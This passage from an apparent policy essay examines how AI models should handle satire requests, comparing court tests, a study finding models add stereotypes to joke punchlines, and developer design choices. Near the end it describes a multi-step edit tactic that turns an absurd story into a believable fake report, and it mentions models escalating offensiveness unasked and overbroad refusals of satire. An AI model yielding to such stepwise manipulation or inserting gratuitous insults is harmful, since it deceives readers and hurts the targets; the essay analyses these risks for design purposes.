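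All three legal systems would probably allow this version. They would differ over a failed one, in which Grubb delivers his speech to applause. An American court would very likely protect it, since hateful opinions are not in themselves illegal there. In Germany it could amount to incitement to hatred if it was likely to disturb the public peace. A Canadian court would apply the two-part test from Mike Ward's case. The revue would count in the writer's favour, but a model can't confirm that it exists.

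### What a model adds without being asked

Grok's offer to go further was unusually blatant, but models may also make jokes more offensive in less noticeable ways. The results on satirical headlines in *Engagement Undermines Safety* suggested this, and the paper also contains a much larger experiment. The researchers gave six open models the opening lines of 10,000 Reddit jokes and asked for punchlines. All the jokes had originally relied on a stereotype, but the researchers used only openings that didn't contain one. The models were small and are now old, so the comparisons matter more than the percentages.

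On average, a trained classifier marked 54.9% of the completed jokes as stereotyped. The figure rose to 59.1% when the researchers told the models to imitate famous comedians. A language model also rated the jokes, and its ratings showed hardly any change in stereotyping, but toxicity rose by about five percentage points by both measures. Without the instruction to imitate comedians, the classifier marked 71% of the jokes as toxic, while the language model marked only 35%.

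The automatic judges of humour also tended to rate the offensive jokes as funnier. The language model rated 81% of the strongly stereotyped jokes as "hilarious", against 69% of those without stereotypes. A developer who has one model write five versions and another pick the funniest could therefore select for stereotypes without meaning to.

Asking for inoffensive jokes helped only a little. The share of stereotyped jokes fell from 61% to 44% for a Mistral model and from 61% to 52% for OLMo, while the share of toxic jokes fell by no more than two points for either. *Engagement Undermines Safety* concludes that the harmful humour is partly built into what the models have learned about jokes. The openings invited stereotypes, so the problem should be smaller for a sketch about road repairs than for Grubb's speech or a roast in the style of a famous insult comic.

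An instruction such as "be funny but not offensive" is therefore a poor substitute for checking the finished draft. The model should look for insults that weren't needed to fulfil the request, and whoever selects among drafts should score humour and abuse separately.

### What a court has and a model lacks

In most of the five requests, the model has to guess at something that a judge could find out.

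| A court has | A model usually has | A possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The published text, with its pictures and layout | A draft that the user may edit, or a post pasted without its setting | Judge the draft as if somebody had copied it alone; ask for the rest of a pasted post |
| Evidence of who read it and how they reacted | Whatever the user mentions | Imagine the likely readers, including those who see only the headline |
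| Testimony and documents about intent | The wording of the request and earlier messages | Consider what the requested features are for, such as the removal of every joke |
| Lawyers for both sides | A user arguing for one side | Have a second model argue the target's case before the first decides |
| Appeals to a higher court | Another attempt by the user | Record the one-sentence message and the decision, and let people review disputed cases |

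The substitute for testimony about intent is better than it looks, because satirists' accounts of what they meant are often unreliable and several of the courts' tests depend on how a reasonable reader would understand the words. A user who asks a model to remove every clue that a story is false has given some evidence that he wants readers to believe it, whatever he says about his purpose.

Opposing argument is harder to replace, because the user can explain, complain and rephrase, while Mayor Holt doesn't know the conversation is happening. A second model could be used to argue her side, but if it was trained like the first, it may have the same blind spots, as the models that wrote the jokes and the automatic judges seemed to. Nobody has shown that a debate between models improves decisions about satire.

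Appeals favour the user in the same way. A refused user can simply open a new conversation, but the target usually learns of the text only after somebody has posted it. A developer could give targets a way to complain and use the recorded decisions to correct the rule. OpenAI already puts short examples in its specification, usually an acceptable and an unacceptable answer to a borderline prompt. The two news items about the statue would make a good pair, because they show how much plausibility matters when the target and the story stay the same.

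### Three choices for the developer

A developer must decide whether to have one rule for the world or a different one for each country. Local rules would follow the different limits that Germans and Americans have chosen, and an American wouldn't be refused a joke because of a German statute. But once somebody posts the poem about Kessel, people in other countries can read it. Local rules would also protect rulers most in the countries that punish criticism of them, and the Oversight Board's tests suggest that models are already more reluctant to criticise those governments.

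OpenAI's current approach combines the two. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes experiments with local versions, including one for students in Estonia that incorporates the national curriculum. Localisation may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts.

The promise about facts does little for satirists, because a model could report everything a president has done and still refuse to write satire about him. One global rule would work better for satire, with local law as an exception that the model discloses, as OpenAI already requires. A user in Canada would then get a line that the model withholds in Germany because of German law, provided the global rule allowed it. Both users would get the same version of the Kessel poem, because the draft rule excludes the sexual lines everywhere.

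Deciding whom to favour in doubtful cases is harder. The case for the speaker is that satire of powerful people justifies considerable offence, and a model that wrongly refuses one request will probably refuse similar requests from everyone else. If the text turns out to be unlawful, a court can still deal with whoever publishes it. The case for the target is that she is absent, and a court may be slow, expensive or too late. The model can also often avoid the harm by changing one line, which burdens the speaker much less than a fine would.

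The draft rule divides doubtful cases by the target's power. Suppose 100 users ask for borderline jokes about private people, and 20 of those users are bullies. If the model drops the doubtful line every time, 80 harmless users get a slightly weaker joke and the bullies lose some of their material. Applying the same policy to politicians would weaken many jokes to protect people who have press officers to respond for them. The division is rough, since a parish councillor has a little public power, and someone filmed falling into a fountain may be famous for a week without having any.

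The last choice is whether a model should write and judge satire under one rule or two. A single rule would be easier to explain and test, and would make a platform's classifier less likely to remove a joke that the same company's chatbot had just written. But a chatbot can revise a draft, whereas a classifier judges words already published. The classifier may also have evidence that the chatbot lacks, such as the account's history and the replies.

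It would make sense for the chatbot and the classifier to use the same questions but handle doubtful cases differently. The chatbot should not write the plausible report about the bronze statue. A classifier that finds the same report among other spoofs on a well-known satirical site should probably leave it up, and could add a notice that the site publishes satire. The threshold for removal should be lower if an anonymous account posts the report the day before an election.

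### Objections to borrowing from the law

Some people will say that the law sets only a minimum, because courts decide what the state may punish or make somebody pay for, and plenty of cruelty falls short of that. The Canadian judges who called mockery of a disabled child repugnant still ruled for the comedian. If a developer copied their result, its model could write jokes about a pupil's hearing aid.

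That is a good reason to use the courts' questions without adopting their verdicts. The draft rule is stricter than American law on the Kessel poem and than Canadian discrimination law on Ellie Marsh. But the law can also be too strict to serve as a minimum. Where insulting the president is a crime, the law forbids some of the most valuable satire, and a company that added its own restrictions to it would make matters worse.

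Another objection is that refusing to write a joke resembles prior restraint, an official order that stops speech before publication. American courts are deeply suspicious of such orders because they silence a speaker before anyone has proved harm. A model's refusal also comes before publication and without a hearing.

A chatbot that refuses a request is only partly like a newspaper that turns down a cartoon. Neither refusal silences anyone, since the cartoonist can take the cartoon elsewhere and the user can write the poem himself or try another chatbot. But OpenAI describes its models as part of a system that interacts with hundreds of millions of users, and no newspaper editor makes decisions for so many writers at once. If several large companies adopted the same cautious rule, trying another chatbot would be unlikely to help.

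Developers can reduce the resemblance by having the model cut a line instead of refusing the whole piece, and tell the user what it cut. They can also let the model polish jokes that users have written themselves. OpenAI allows this for sensitive text because the user already has the content, so the extra risk is small. That reasoning works for a satirist who needs help with the metre of a rude poem, but less well for Ellie's classmate, because better jokes about Ellie would hurt her more, so the question about delivery should still apply.

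Satire can still serve as a pretext. Somebody who wants to accuse Mayor Holt of theft can ask for "a satirical article", just as Böhmermann announced that his poem was an example of what the law forbids. Under the draft rule, the decision depends on what the piece would tell readers, whom it mocks and where it will appear, not on whether the user calls it satire or journalism.

A more effective trick is to ask for the absurd story about the gold statue, which the model should write, and then request small edits. First the statue must be shorter than the cathedral, then it must be bronze, then it must stay out of the pothole. Each change looks trivial, but after five or six of them the user has the wire-service report that the model would have declined to write at the start. The model therefore has to apply the questions to the whole piece again after every edit. When an edit removes the last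 impossible detail, the model should explain that the story has become believable and offer to add a different absurdity.
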